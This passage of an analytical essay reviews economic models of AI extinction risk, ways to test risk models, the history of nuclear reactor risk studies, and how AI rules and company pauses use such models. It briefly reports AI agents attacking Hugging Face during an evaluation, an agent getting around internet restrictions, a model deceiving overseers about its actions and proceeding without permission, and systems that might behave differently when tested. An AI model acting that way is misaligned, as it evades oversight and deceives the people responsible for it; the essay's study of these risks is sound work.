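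People who stayed at home in 2020 also had a good idea of how this protected them, while no known measure against AI catastrophe has such a clear effect. In Jones's favour, Covid mostly killed older people, whereas extinction would take everyone's remaining years, so preventing it is worth more per life. The pandemic shows that a society will make large sacrifices against a visible danger, but it gives little guidance on how much to spend over a decade on a disputed one.

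### Risking extinction for growth and longer lives

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in return for the possible benefits of AI. The paper appeared in a journal in 2024.

Suppose γ is 2 and today's average American consumption is set at 1. Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption. The utility of a year with consumption c is then 7 − 1/c, with death at zero. A year of life today is worth 6, and doubling consumption raises that to 6.5. Even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7, a gain of one sixth, whereas extinction would reduce it to zero.

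Jones assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and that 1% of people die each year. He discounts the future by a further 1% a year, after allowing for births. Total welfare without AI is then 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or about 342. Using AI is worthwhile if the chance of survival times 342 exceeds 325, so the society should accept a risk of up to 4.9%.

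If AI also halves mortality, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, welfare rises to about 458 and the acceptable risk to 29%. Almost all of this increase comes from the longer lives, since halving mortality without any extra growth would justify a risk of 26%. Jones explains that longer lives have such a large effect because they are in the same units as the risk of extinction, so the ceiling on utility doesn't limit their value.

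The next table changes one assumption at a time. The first four rows are Jones's results, and the last two apply his formula to other values.

| Assumptions | Acceptable risk, mortality unchanged | Acceptable risk, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 2, growth of 10% | 4.9% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 27% |
| γ = 1.01, almost logarithmic | 35% | 57% |
| γ = 2, infinite consumption at once | 7.1% | 30% |
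| γ = 2, year of life worth twice as much | 2.6% | 27% |
| γ = 2, no discounting beyond mortality | 3.5% | 52% |

The acceptable risk depends more on whether utility has a ceiling than on how rich AI makes people. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction, a result that Jones finds unappealing. Logarithmic utility can also make the answer very sensitive to the size of the risk. In a simpler version of the model, AI raises growth to 10% and carries a fixed risk of extinction for every year it runs. Jones tries two values for this risk, both of which he says he made up. At 1% a year, the society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a total risk of one in three. At 2% a year, it never uses the AI.

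The model also implies that rich and poor people should disagree about how much risk to accept, a conflict that a single acceptable risk for the whole world would hide. If γ is 2, someone with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at 2.5 times their own yearly consumption, while the average American values it at 6 times theirs. For growth of 10%, the poorer person would accept a yearly risk of 4%, and the average American would accept 1.7%.

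Caring more about the future can raise or lower the extinction risk a society would accept from AI. If AI brings only economic growth, a more patient society accepts less risk, because extinction would destroy a long future that would have become rich anyway. If AI also makes people live longer, a more patient society accepts more risk, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives. In one of Jones's cases, with very little discounting and halved mortality, the acceptable risk exceeds 90%.

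That last result depends on the choice being now or never. If people could wait twenty years and build a safer system, later generations would still get their longer lives, and a planner who cared about those generations would usually wait. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI until safety research has reduced the risk, but his model doesn't include this option.

He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, since nobody would be left to carry on. Anyone who agrees should accept less risk than the table shows.

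### Why another planner stops at 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter conclusion. Their planner decides whether to develop an AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task and takes over the main decisions. If the AI is aligned, consumption grows by 30% a year instead of 1.75%. If it is misaligned, everyone dies immediately. With a discount rate of 3% and γ at 1.5, the planner goes ahead only if the risk is below 0.28%. (One passage of the paper gives 0.0028%, but the full results show that this is a slip.)

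This is far below Jones's 4.9%, even though growth is faster and risk aversion lower, both of which should make the planner accept more risk. The difference comes from the value of a year of life, which Jones keeps at six years' consumption whatever the value of γ. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of a subsistence minimum, at which a year of life is worth nothing, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, subsistence would be $1 a year and an extra year of life would be worth about $20 million, compared with Jones's figure of $250,000.

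| γ | Their acceptable risk | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Acceptable risk with Jones's value of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 7.8% |

Growiec and Prettner call their results extremely sensitive to risk aversion. The table shows that much of this sensitivity comes from the implied value of life, which rises more than four thousandfold as γ goes from 1 to 2. With a more realistic subsistence level of $1,000 a year, their baseline planner would accept a risk of about 9%. The 0.28% figure therefore only weakly supports the view that AI must be almost perfectly safe before anyone builds it.

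The baseline planner also accepts certain extinction if it comes at least 196 years after the AI takes over. At a discount rate of 3%, welfare in 196 years counts for about 0.28% of welfare today, so certain extinction then is about as bad as a 0.28% chance of extinction now. A planner who cared equally about people born in different centuries would reject both the discount rate and this trade. If the yearly danger instead keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the baseline planner never builds the AI.

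In the baseline, making the planner more patient by lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% reduces the acceptable immediate risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. With logarithmic utility, the same change raises it from 45% to 88%. Utility in the baseline has a ceiling that people would eventually approach even with slow growth, so AI only gets them there sooner. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so the advantage of faster growth keeps increasing, and a patient planner gives more weight to those later gains.

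Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay for safety if nobody could stop AI. With logarithmic utility, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Consumption in this scenario grows by 30% a year, so even after giving up that share, people would be back at their original level in about seven years. They conclude that current underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But the calculation assumes that the payment eliminates the risk completely, so it has no parameter for the effectiveness of safety spending. It estimates the value of eliminating the risk, but a government also needs to know how much its spending would reduce that risk.

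### Bostrom and the cost of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to build superintelligence on a person-affecting view, which he takes to count only the interests of people who already exist. All these people will eventually die without much better medicine, so he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. In his simplest model, a successful launch lets people with 40 years left live for 1,400, so launching raises their life expectancy at any risk of catastrophe below 97%. More complicated models include discounting, progress in safety, and extra years that become less valuable as life gets longer. He finds that even high risks are often worth accepting, and that giving more weight to the worst-off favours an earlier launch.

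For many parameter values, however, he finds that the best strategy is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. To see why, suppose 1% of today's population dies each year and an immediate launch has a 20% risk of killing everyone. Waiting a year saves more of these people than it loses only if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. A year's delay may achieve less than that if researchers have no advanced system to study, but it might reduce the risk by several points once they have one to test.

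The result also depends heavily on whom we count. Suppose we include a hundred future generations, each as large as the present population, who would get the benefits of AI whether it arrived this year or next. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by about 0.01 percentage points. In his forum post of the paper, Bostrom explains that he left out this impersonal perspective, on which the aim would be to minimise existential risk, and that an overall judgment would have to consider other factors too.

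Critics in forum discussions of the paper still found the framing dangerous. One objected that it justifies a deal in which 97% of people die so that the other 3% can live much longer. The reply was that the 97% limit concerns only life expectancy and that the later models account for some of what that measure leaves out. Another critic expected people to use the surgery comparison to argue for acceleration and forget the caveats. A supporter replied that a pause would itself harm billions of living people by delaying medical progress.

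The supporter is right that delay has victims, and models with no penalty for waiting leave them out. But many living people would refuse to risk their children's lives, or the survival of their country or species, for a chance of living for centuries. Counting only existing people therefore leads to Bostrom's conclusion only if they mainly want to live longer. The pause he recommends would also come when rivals were close to deploying and most tempted to go first, as in Tan's model of a race.

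Small technical choices can also change the results of such models. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, a forum post, adds the option of pausing to Jones's model. Its original program returned solutions that were only locally optimal. After a correction in August 2025, a pause is optimal in some cases.

### Which conclusions survive

All these models support cheap safety measures that don't delay AI. Suppose such a measure cost 0.1% of GDP a year for a decade, about $85 per American per year, and cut a 1% risk of extinction by a tenth. With Jones's value of life, its benefits would be about twelve times its costs, and it would still roughly break even if the original risk were 0.1%. Even a planner who would accept a one-in-three risk for the sake of growth would want this measure, because it would reduce the risk without delaying AI. Jones's simulations don't include measures this cost-effective.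 Even at the top of his range for the effectiveness of spending, the same total, 1% of a year's GDP, eliminates less than 5% of the removable risk.

Thompson points out that such work assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. If half of such systems did no harm, the benefit of the cheap measure would fall to about six times its cost, so it would still be a good investment. The benefit of spending several per cent of GDP does not exceed its cost by such a wide margin.

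A second conclusion is that growth alone can't justify a large risk if utility has a ceiling and a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. With γ at 2 and each model's baseline discount rate, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only about 7% in Jones's model and about 9% in Growiec and Prettner's. Someone who would accept a risk of one in three must therefore believe that utility has no ceiling or that AI would greatly lengthen lives.

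Longer lives have a large effect in every version of Jones's model and in Bostrom's. Whether that effect is a reason to hurry depends on how many people would die during a delay, how much safer the delay would make AI, and how much weight future generations receive. Economists can estimate the number of deaths from mortality tables. Estimating the gain in safety requires evidence about safety research that nobody yet has, and how much weight to give future generations is an ethical choice that data cannot settle.

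## Testing a model of an event that has not happened

The cost–benefit models take the probability of catastrophe as given. Validating a model means checking its assumptions or outputs against observations. An insurer can check a flood model against flood records, but nobody has past cases against which to check the probability of an AI catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues add that even near misses are poorly documented. They describe a dilemma in which showing that a risk model is accurate requires the outcomes that the model is meant to prevent.

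The experts at their workshop did not resolve this, but they suggested partial substitutes, each of which can expose only some kinds of mistake.

### Partial tests

Researchers can test one part of a model when they can't test the whole. Shutdown experiments provide evidence about the assumption that capable systems protect themselves, and the laboratory trial with novices showed that forecasters had greatly overestimated how many people would finish the core tasks. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing such results with a model's estimates before adding the results to the model. A modeller who has already adjusted the model to fit a trial can't use the same trial to test it.

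Measuring one parameter of a risk model accurately may do little to improve the overall estimate. Suppose the estimate is the product of five parameters, each of which could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 12, and measuring one parameter exactly reduces this only to 9. But if that parameter could have been wrong by a factor of 30, measuring it reduces the product's uncertainty from a factor of about 57 to 9.

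Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see how much its conclusions change. It helps modellers find the parameter most worth measuring. If a large change in an input hardly affects the result, an error in that input matters less. If the conclusion reverses within an input's plausible range, reporting a single number is misleading. However, modellers can vary only the inputs they have thought of. *AI 2027* varied many parameters but left fixed the one that determined when its faster curve became infinite.

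Another test is whether the ranking of causes stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. Causes can be ranked by Shapley value, which is the average amount each one adds across every order of counting them. Suppose AI doubles the number of attacks and triples the chance that each succeeds, so damage rises from 1 to 6. If we count the extra attacks first, they add 1 and the higher success rate adds 4. If we count the success rate first, it adds 2 and the extra attacks add 3. The Shapley values are therefore 2 for the extra attacks and 3 for the success rate. If a second group of experts gives different numbers but the success rate still comes first, the ranking doesn't depend on which of the two groups the modellers asked. It could still be wrong, for example if both groups used a model that left out the defenders' response.

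*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recommends checking a model of large disasters against smaller and more common ones. This works only if the two follow the same pattern. Suppose incidents that cost over $10 million happen ten times a year, and that each tenfold increase in cost makes them ten times rarer. Incidents over $10 billion would then happen once a century. If each tenfold increase made them only three times rarer, they would happen about every three years, and if it made them 30 times rarer, about once in 2,700 years. A few years of good records could show which of these patterns the smaller incidents follow, but not that the pattern continues up to $10 billion.

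Records of AI incidents are poor. Jackson and colleagues report that estimates of damage vary widely between sources, and that databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part. Some catastrophes may also have no smaller version to learn from. A long history of ransomware losses would provide almost no evidence about whether an AI system could take control from humanity.

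### When models agree

Weather forecasters often combine several models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. They can score the models against new results every day. Models of AI catastrophe have no such scores, so weighting them would require another judgment. Jackson and colleagues argue that comparing several models is still useful because disagreement can show which assumption matters most. If two models differ only in whether defenders adapt, and one gives a risk of 10% and the other 1%, we know to investigate whether defenders would adapt.

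Agreement between models can raise confidence, but how much depends on what the models have in common. Suppose two models each have a 10% chance of being seriously wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. If instead half of each model's 10% comes from a shared assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and the rest is independent, the chance that both are wrong is about 5.3%. Adding more models with the same assumption cannot bring the chance that all of them are wrong below 5%.

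Carlsmith's chain, Tan's race and Jones's cost–benefit model all treat catastrophe as a single event. If all three supported the same policy, that would not be evidence that the policy also protects against the gradual decline Kasirzadeh describes.

Ord and colleagues give an example of arguments that share much less. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists replied with three arguments, each covering a case in which the ones before it fail. First, several theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. Second, even if it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes without harming the Earth. Third, if black holes could be both stable and uncharged, the fast-growing kind would have destroyed dense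 stars that astronomers can still see.

An AI developer might likewise argue both that a system is unable to cause great harm and that, if it were able, monitoring would catch it. But the two arguments can fail together if the evidence for both comes from tests in which the system could tell it was being tested and behave differently.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

When experts calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, Ord and colleagues point out, they have calculated its chance if their argument is sound. The argument may contain a mistake, and the chance of a mistake is usually far greater than one in a billion. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. The overall probability is then:

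P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the calculated risk multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the risk if the argument fails, multiplied by the chance that it fails. Suppose a model gives a risk of one in a million but has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the risk is 1% if it is wrong. The second term is then 1% of 1%, or one in ten thousand. This is a hundred times the model's figure, so nearly all the total risk comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

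The same correction lowers a very high estimate. In the last row of this table, which uses invented values, it reduces a 90% risk to 64.5%:

| Model's estimate | Chance that the model is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1% | 1% | About one in 10,000 |
| 5% | 30% | 1% | 3.8% |
| 5% | 30% | 20% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 30% | 5% | 64.5% |

Someone who derives near-certain doom or near-certain safety from a long argument should therefore be less confident than the argument implies. For a moderate estimate, such as Carlsmith's original 5%, the correction could raise or lower the probability. Ord and colleagues consider the correction minor for moderate probabilities because they have in mind physics arguments that rarely fail. It matters more for models of AI risk, which are much more likely to be wrong.

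Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways an argument can fail. The background theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without knowing about radioactivity, which helps keep the planet warm. The model may omit something the theory covers. In 1954 the designers of an American nuclear bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they neglected reactions involving one form of lithium. Finally, someone may miscalculate, as when NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

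Models of AI risk can fail in all three ways. If trained systems don't pursue anything like a reward function, the power-seeking theorems rest on the wrong theory of those systems. A model of cyber risk that leaves out the defenders' response is incomplete, and the bug in the *AI 2027* forecast was a mistake in calculation.

Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of scientific papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. This is a lower bound on serious errors, since many flawed papers are never retracted. Longer arguments have more places to go wrong. One safety argument for an American particle collider took about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one. Nobody noticed that the argument had a flaw until the collider had run for five years. It treated the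 Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe, although nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had not survived. Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark corrected the flaw and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

The method's weak point is that it needs a figure for the risk if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest quantity to estimate. In the first row of the table, lowering that figure from 1% to 0.01% would reduce the overall risk from about one in 10,000 to about one in 500,000. The formula doesn't provide this figure, but it does show that anyone who claims a tiny risk must also defend estimates of the chance that the argument fails and the risk if it does. It also shows that checking the argument may reduce the risk estimate more than refining the original calculation.

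### What happened to the Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers once had much the same problem as AI modellers do now. In the 1960s, a contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between one in 100 million and one in ten quadrillion per year. According to Bartel's history *WASH-1400* (2016), the agency didn't believe the estimate and attributed the error to uncertainty about common-cause accidents, in which one fault disables several safety systems.

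The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which took 60 people three years, used fault trees and event trees to estimate that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The study put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at about a factor of five either way, which for core melts would mean between once in 100,000 years and once in 4,000. American commercial plants of this type had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. That record could hardly test the estimate, because even if the true rate were once in 1,000 years, there would have been an 82% chance of no meltdown.

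The commission later asked seven experts to review the study. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), they could not determine whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty. The study had treated common-cause failures inadequately, which lowered the estimate, and had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which raised it. They also noted that no fault tree can be shown to be complete. But they judged the method sound and recommended using it more widely.

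Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, an industry-side reply, argued that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high. But it also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13, so the two sides disagreed far more about the direction of the error than about the size of the uncertainty.

In January 1979 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. The study had identified small losses of coolant and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that regulators' priorities did not reflect this.

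### What later accidents showed

One accident is weak evidence about a rate, but the world's reactors have since run for much longer. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, lists three significant accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in over 20,000 reactor-years. At the study's central rate, we would expect about one core melt in that time, and the probability of three or more would be 8%. If we count each of the three reactors that melted at Fukushima, the total is five, and the probability of five or more is about 0.4%. This calculation assumes that the meltdowns were independent, but a single tsunami caused all three at Fukushima. The reviewers thought the study had handled this kind of common cause badly.

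Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core melts, or one per 1,900 reactor-years. That rate is about ten times the study's central rate and twice the top of its range. But many of the ten happened at experimental reactors, and most happened in the industry's early years. Operators and regulators also learned from each major accident, so the average overstates today's risk.

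The study covered only American water-cooled plants of the 1970s, so the worldwide record is not a strict test of it. Chernobyl, for example, had a very different design. But the record does suggest that the central estimate would have been too optimistic if applied to reactors everywhere, and that a factor of five was too narrow a range for that purpose.

The study was more successful at ranking dangers. It found that small losses of coolant mattered more than engineers had thought and that the large pipe breaks they had designed for mattered less. It also drew attention to the loss of all electrical power at a plant, which American regulators addressed in a 1988 rule. Bartel reports that Robert Budnitz, one of the seven reviewers, said 40 years later that the study had missed no important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right". His view of the frequencies is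 hard to reconcile with the higher counts of core melts, but missing no important sequence is impressive, given how much the reviewers had worried about completeness.

AI modellers can't count on the same success. A large release of radioactivity required the reactor's fuel to melt, so analysts could work backwards from that one event, but there is no one event that has to precede every AI catastrophe. Reactors of similar design also run for decades, so experience with one applies to others, whereas developers replace AI systems within months. An AI system, unlike a reactor, might change its behaviour because someone is inspecting it. Three Mile Island harmed few people, if any, and led to better reactors. People could learn from a serious AI accident in the same way only if it stopped well short of the catastrophe that the models describe.

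### Keeping a model open to correction

Lewis and colleagues found that the reactor study was so hard to follow that outsiders struggled to check its calculations. Modellers can avoid this by publishing a list of their assumptions, with the evidence for each and how confident they are in it. Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping such a list up to date so that people can see which assumptions a new finding undermines. For a biological model, the modeller might list the estimated share of novices who complete the core laboratory tasks without AI, and note that the estimate rests on only five successes in the 2025 trial and that the true share could easily be half or twice as high.

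The list should also state in advance what would change the estimate. Workshop participants generally preferred to revise a model whenever the evidence changes, rather than only at fixed dates. For instance, a developer might release a much more capable system, or somebody might document a new kind of attack. A modeller can be more precise and write, for example, that the uplift estimate will double if a new trial finds twice the success rate with AI. Without such a commitment, a modeller can easily explain away an unwelcome result.

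Other people also need to check the work. Ord and colleagues recommend independent replication, and a "red" team that tries to show a danger while a "blue" team tries to assess it objectively. Such checks seem rare in AI safety research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a small pilot study of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, but none of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and ten is too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that researchers admit uncertainty much more often than they have someone else test their claims.

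Modellers should publish revised figures next to the old ones and explain each change, as the *AI 2027* forecasters did after titotal's critique. A series of revisions can reveal a bias that no single estimate shows. If a modeller has raised an estimate five times in a row, readers have reason to suspect that it is still too low, because a modeller who responded fully to the evidence each time would be about as likely to lower the next estimate as to raise it.

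## How risk models enter decisions

Legislators and companies already use risk models, although researchers have not agreed on how to test them. Some rules require developers to model catastrophic risk, but decisions about particular AI systems mostly depend on test results or past incidents.

### What the rules require

Developers who sign the EU's code of practice commit to modelling every systemic risk they identify, including loss of control and help with cyber or biological attacks. Measure 3.3 of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, calls for "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods". The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. It names no method, so a developer can't tell from the definition whether to run a simulation with thousands of draws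 or write a few pages on how an attack might unfold. According to *The GPAI Code of Practice*, a guide from the think tank interface, the AI Act uses such broad terms deliberately, so that new developments won't make them obsolete.

Under Measure 3.4, the developer must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate can be a single word, such as "moderate". Signing the code is voluntary, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following it is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act.

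California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess "catastrophic risk" and publish the results. Jackson and colleagues describe its definition as covering risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues uses a much higher cost threshold of $100 billion, so a cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage would count in California but would not qualify on cost in the survey. By Jackson and colleagues' description, the California definition sets a size for the harm but no numerical probability, so one developer could report a one-in-a-million risk that another considers too unlikely to mention. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both sets of rules with one procedure, using "systemic" for the risks that fall under either.

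### Capability thresholds and safety cases

A developer can do all this modelling and still base its decision mainly on the system's capabilities. For the main kinds of risk, the EU code requires signatories to define tiers by capability and lets them add estimates of risk if they choose. They must take their modelling into account and leave a safety margin, but the code sets no level of estimated risk at which they have to stop. The "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own framework is also defined by capability.

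Jackson and colleagues object that a capability is a source of risk, not a measure of it. Two companies might have systems that solve the same hacking tasks, but one gives access to 50 vetted security researchers while the other lets anyone download its system. Both systems reach the same capability threshold, but the freely available one probably adds far more risk.

Developers can test a system's capabilities before release, whereas estimating risk also requires figures for attackers, defenders and damage, most of which come from judgment. Capability thresholds are therefore useful as warnings, but a developer can't work out from them how much protection is enough, because that depends on the size of the risk. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks, which would cover more than capability but still would not estimate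 harm.

OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, they would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity is also only distantly related to harm, since a model might predict text better because it has learned more about poetry or about viruses.

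A safety case is an attempt to connect test results to a conclusion about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases, and *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* suggested that companies and governments could use them for AI.

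On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge at each level of capability, making it hard to argue for safety as rigorously as in aviation. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage of development or deployment. Reviewing models during development makes sense, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, and a review just before their release would have come too late.

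Jackson and colleagues point out that a safety case is not meant to cover every danger or to estimate probabilities, and they suggest using risk models to supply some of its evidence. For example, a developer might show that its monitoring catches 99% of agents' attempts to break out of a test environment. If agents make ten attempts a year, about one will succeed every ten years. If they make 10,000, about two will succeed every week. To argue that the monitoring is good enough, the developer therefore needs to estimate the number of attempts and the damage from each success.

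### What prompted the pauses of 2026

The companies attribute most of the pauses to incidents and tests. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons: the attack and preliminary evidence that the model Astra might have reached the Critical cyber threshold. It adds that rapid progress in the company's research made the work more urgent.

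In September an agent got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and the company paused training on its most capable models. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was separate. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A company might withhold a dishonest assistant for that reason alone, whatever it thought about catastrophic risk.

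Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. According to InfoCom, the company told the news site TechCrunch that it had decided this independently of any safety incidents. This leaves open whether a test, a risk model or something else prompted the delay.

None of the companies cited an estimated probability of catastrophe as a reason for pausing. Risk models may still have influenced them indirectly, since a company needs some account of how a hacking system could cause severe harm before it can choose a Critical threshold. But the pauses are much better evidence that companies respond to visible failures than that they act on calculated risk. Some dangers may not produce a smaller incident first, so a company that waits for one may act too late.

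### One measure and several decision rules

A decision can depend heavily on the probability of harm. Suppose a safety measure requires giving up 2 units of value and halves the probability p of losing 1,000 units. The measure reduces the expected loss by 500p units, so it is worthwhile when p exceeds 0.4%.

| Initial risk | Expected loss without the measure | Expected loss with it, including the cost |
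|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.4% | 4 | 4 |
| 1% | 10 | 7 |
| 50% | 500 | 252 |

The measure is worth adopting if the risk is 1%, but not if it is 0.1%. Two people who put the risk at 1% and 50% should therefore both adopt it, even though they disagree far more than two people who put it at 0.1% and 1%. A developer who followed the EU code could describe both 0.1% and 1% as "unlikely", and a reader couldn't tell from that word whether the measure was worth adopting.

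The table assumes that each person has a single probability. A government that hears both estimates needs a rule to choose between or combine them. It could, for example, give each estimate a weight and maximise expected value. If 0.1% and 1% get equal weight, the average is 0.55% and the measure is worth adopting. If the 1% estimate gets less than a third of the weight, the measure is no longer worth adopting.

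A precautionary rule gives priority to avoiding the worst case, but people apply it in different ways. Comparing only the worst outcomes would rule out every imperfect precaution. The measure here halves the risk without removing it, so the worst outcome is a loss of 1,000 without the measure and 1,002 with it. A more sensible version of the rule uses the highest credible probability, here 1%, which justifies adopting the measure.

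A choice's regret is how much worse it does than the choice that would have been best had the true probability been known. Adopting the measure has a regret of 1.5 units if the risk is 0.1%, while rejecting it has a regret of 3 units if the risk is 1%. Minimax regret means taking the choice with the smaller maximum regret, which is again to adopt the measure.

Robust choice means choosing an option that does acceptably well on every credible estimate. Its strictest form accepts a measure only if the benefits exceed the cost on every estimate, so it rejects this measure when the estimates are 0.1% and 1%. The next table shows the most a decision-maker would pay to halve the risk under each rule.

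| Rule | Estimates of 0.1% and 1% | Estimates of 1% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, equal weights | 2.75 | 127.5 |
| Precaution, highest estimate | 5 | 250 |
| Minimax regret | 2.75 | 127.5 |
| Strict robust choice | 0.5 | 5 |

Minimax regret gives the same answers as equal weighting here because there are only two options and the benefit rises in proportion to the risk. It therefore amounts to treating the highest and lowest estimates as equally likely, so it does not avoid assigning probabilities to them. Both minimax regret and the precautionary rule are also very sensitive to whose estimates are included. Adding one person who puts the risk at 50% to the pair at 0.1% and 1% raises the precautionary limit from 5 to 250. Anyone who uses these rules still has to judge which estimates are credible, so the rules do not settle the dispute about expert probabilities.

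Precaution works best when acting on a false alarm does little harm. If OpenAI's teams can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority monitoring alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. They don't need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe to decide this, because interrupting a run usually does far less harm than letting an agent break into another company. Similarly, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

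A decision-maker can also pay for more evidence before deciding. If risk estimates of 0.1% and 1% get equal weight, a study that revealed the true risk would have a 50% chance of preventing an unnecessary purchase and saving 1.5 units. The study is therefore worth at most 0.75 units, and less if it might be wrong or if the danger could arrive before it finishes. If the estimates are 1% and 50%, the same study is worth nothing for this decision, because the measure is worth buying either way. Researchers who want to influence policy should therefore look for uncertainties that would change a choice, which may not be the largest ones.

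Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. Calculating the value of information identifies cases where waiting has no benefit, but it doesn't remove the dilemma.

### Why costly policies need stronger arguments

Robust policies are attractive because people can agree on them without settling the probability of catastrophe. A measure that costs 0.2 units and cuts the risk by a quarter is worth taking whether that probability is 0.1%, 1% or 50%. Incident reporting and pre-release testing may be robust in this way, especially since they also help against ordinary accidents and crime.

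This agreement soon ends as measures become more expensive. Suppose an alternative costs 100 units and removes the whole risk. It is worth choosing over doing nothing if the risk is above 10%, but over the measure that costs 2 units and halves the risk only if the risk is above 19.6%, because removing the remaining half costs another 98 units. The people who put the risk at 1% and 50% agreed on the cheap measure but disagree about this one. A long halt to AI development is more like the expensive measure, so showing that cheap precautions are worthwhile at almost every risk estimate is not enough to justify one.

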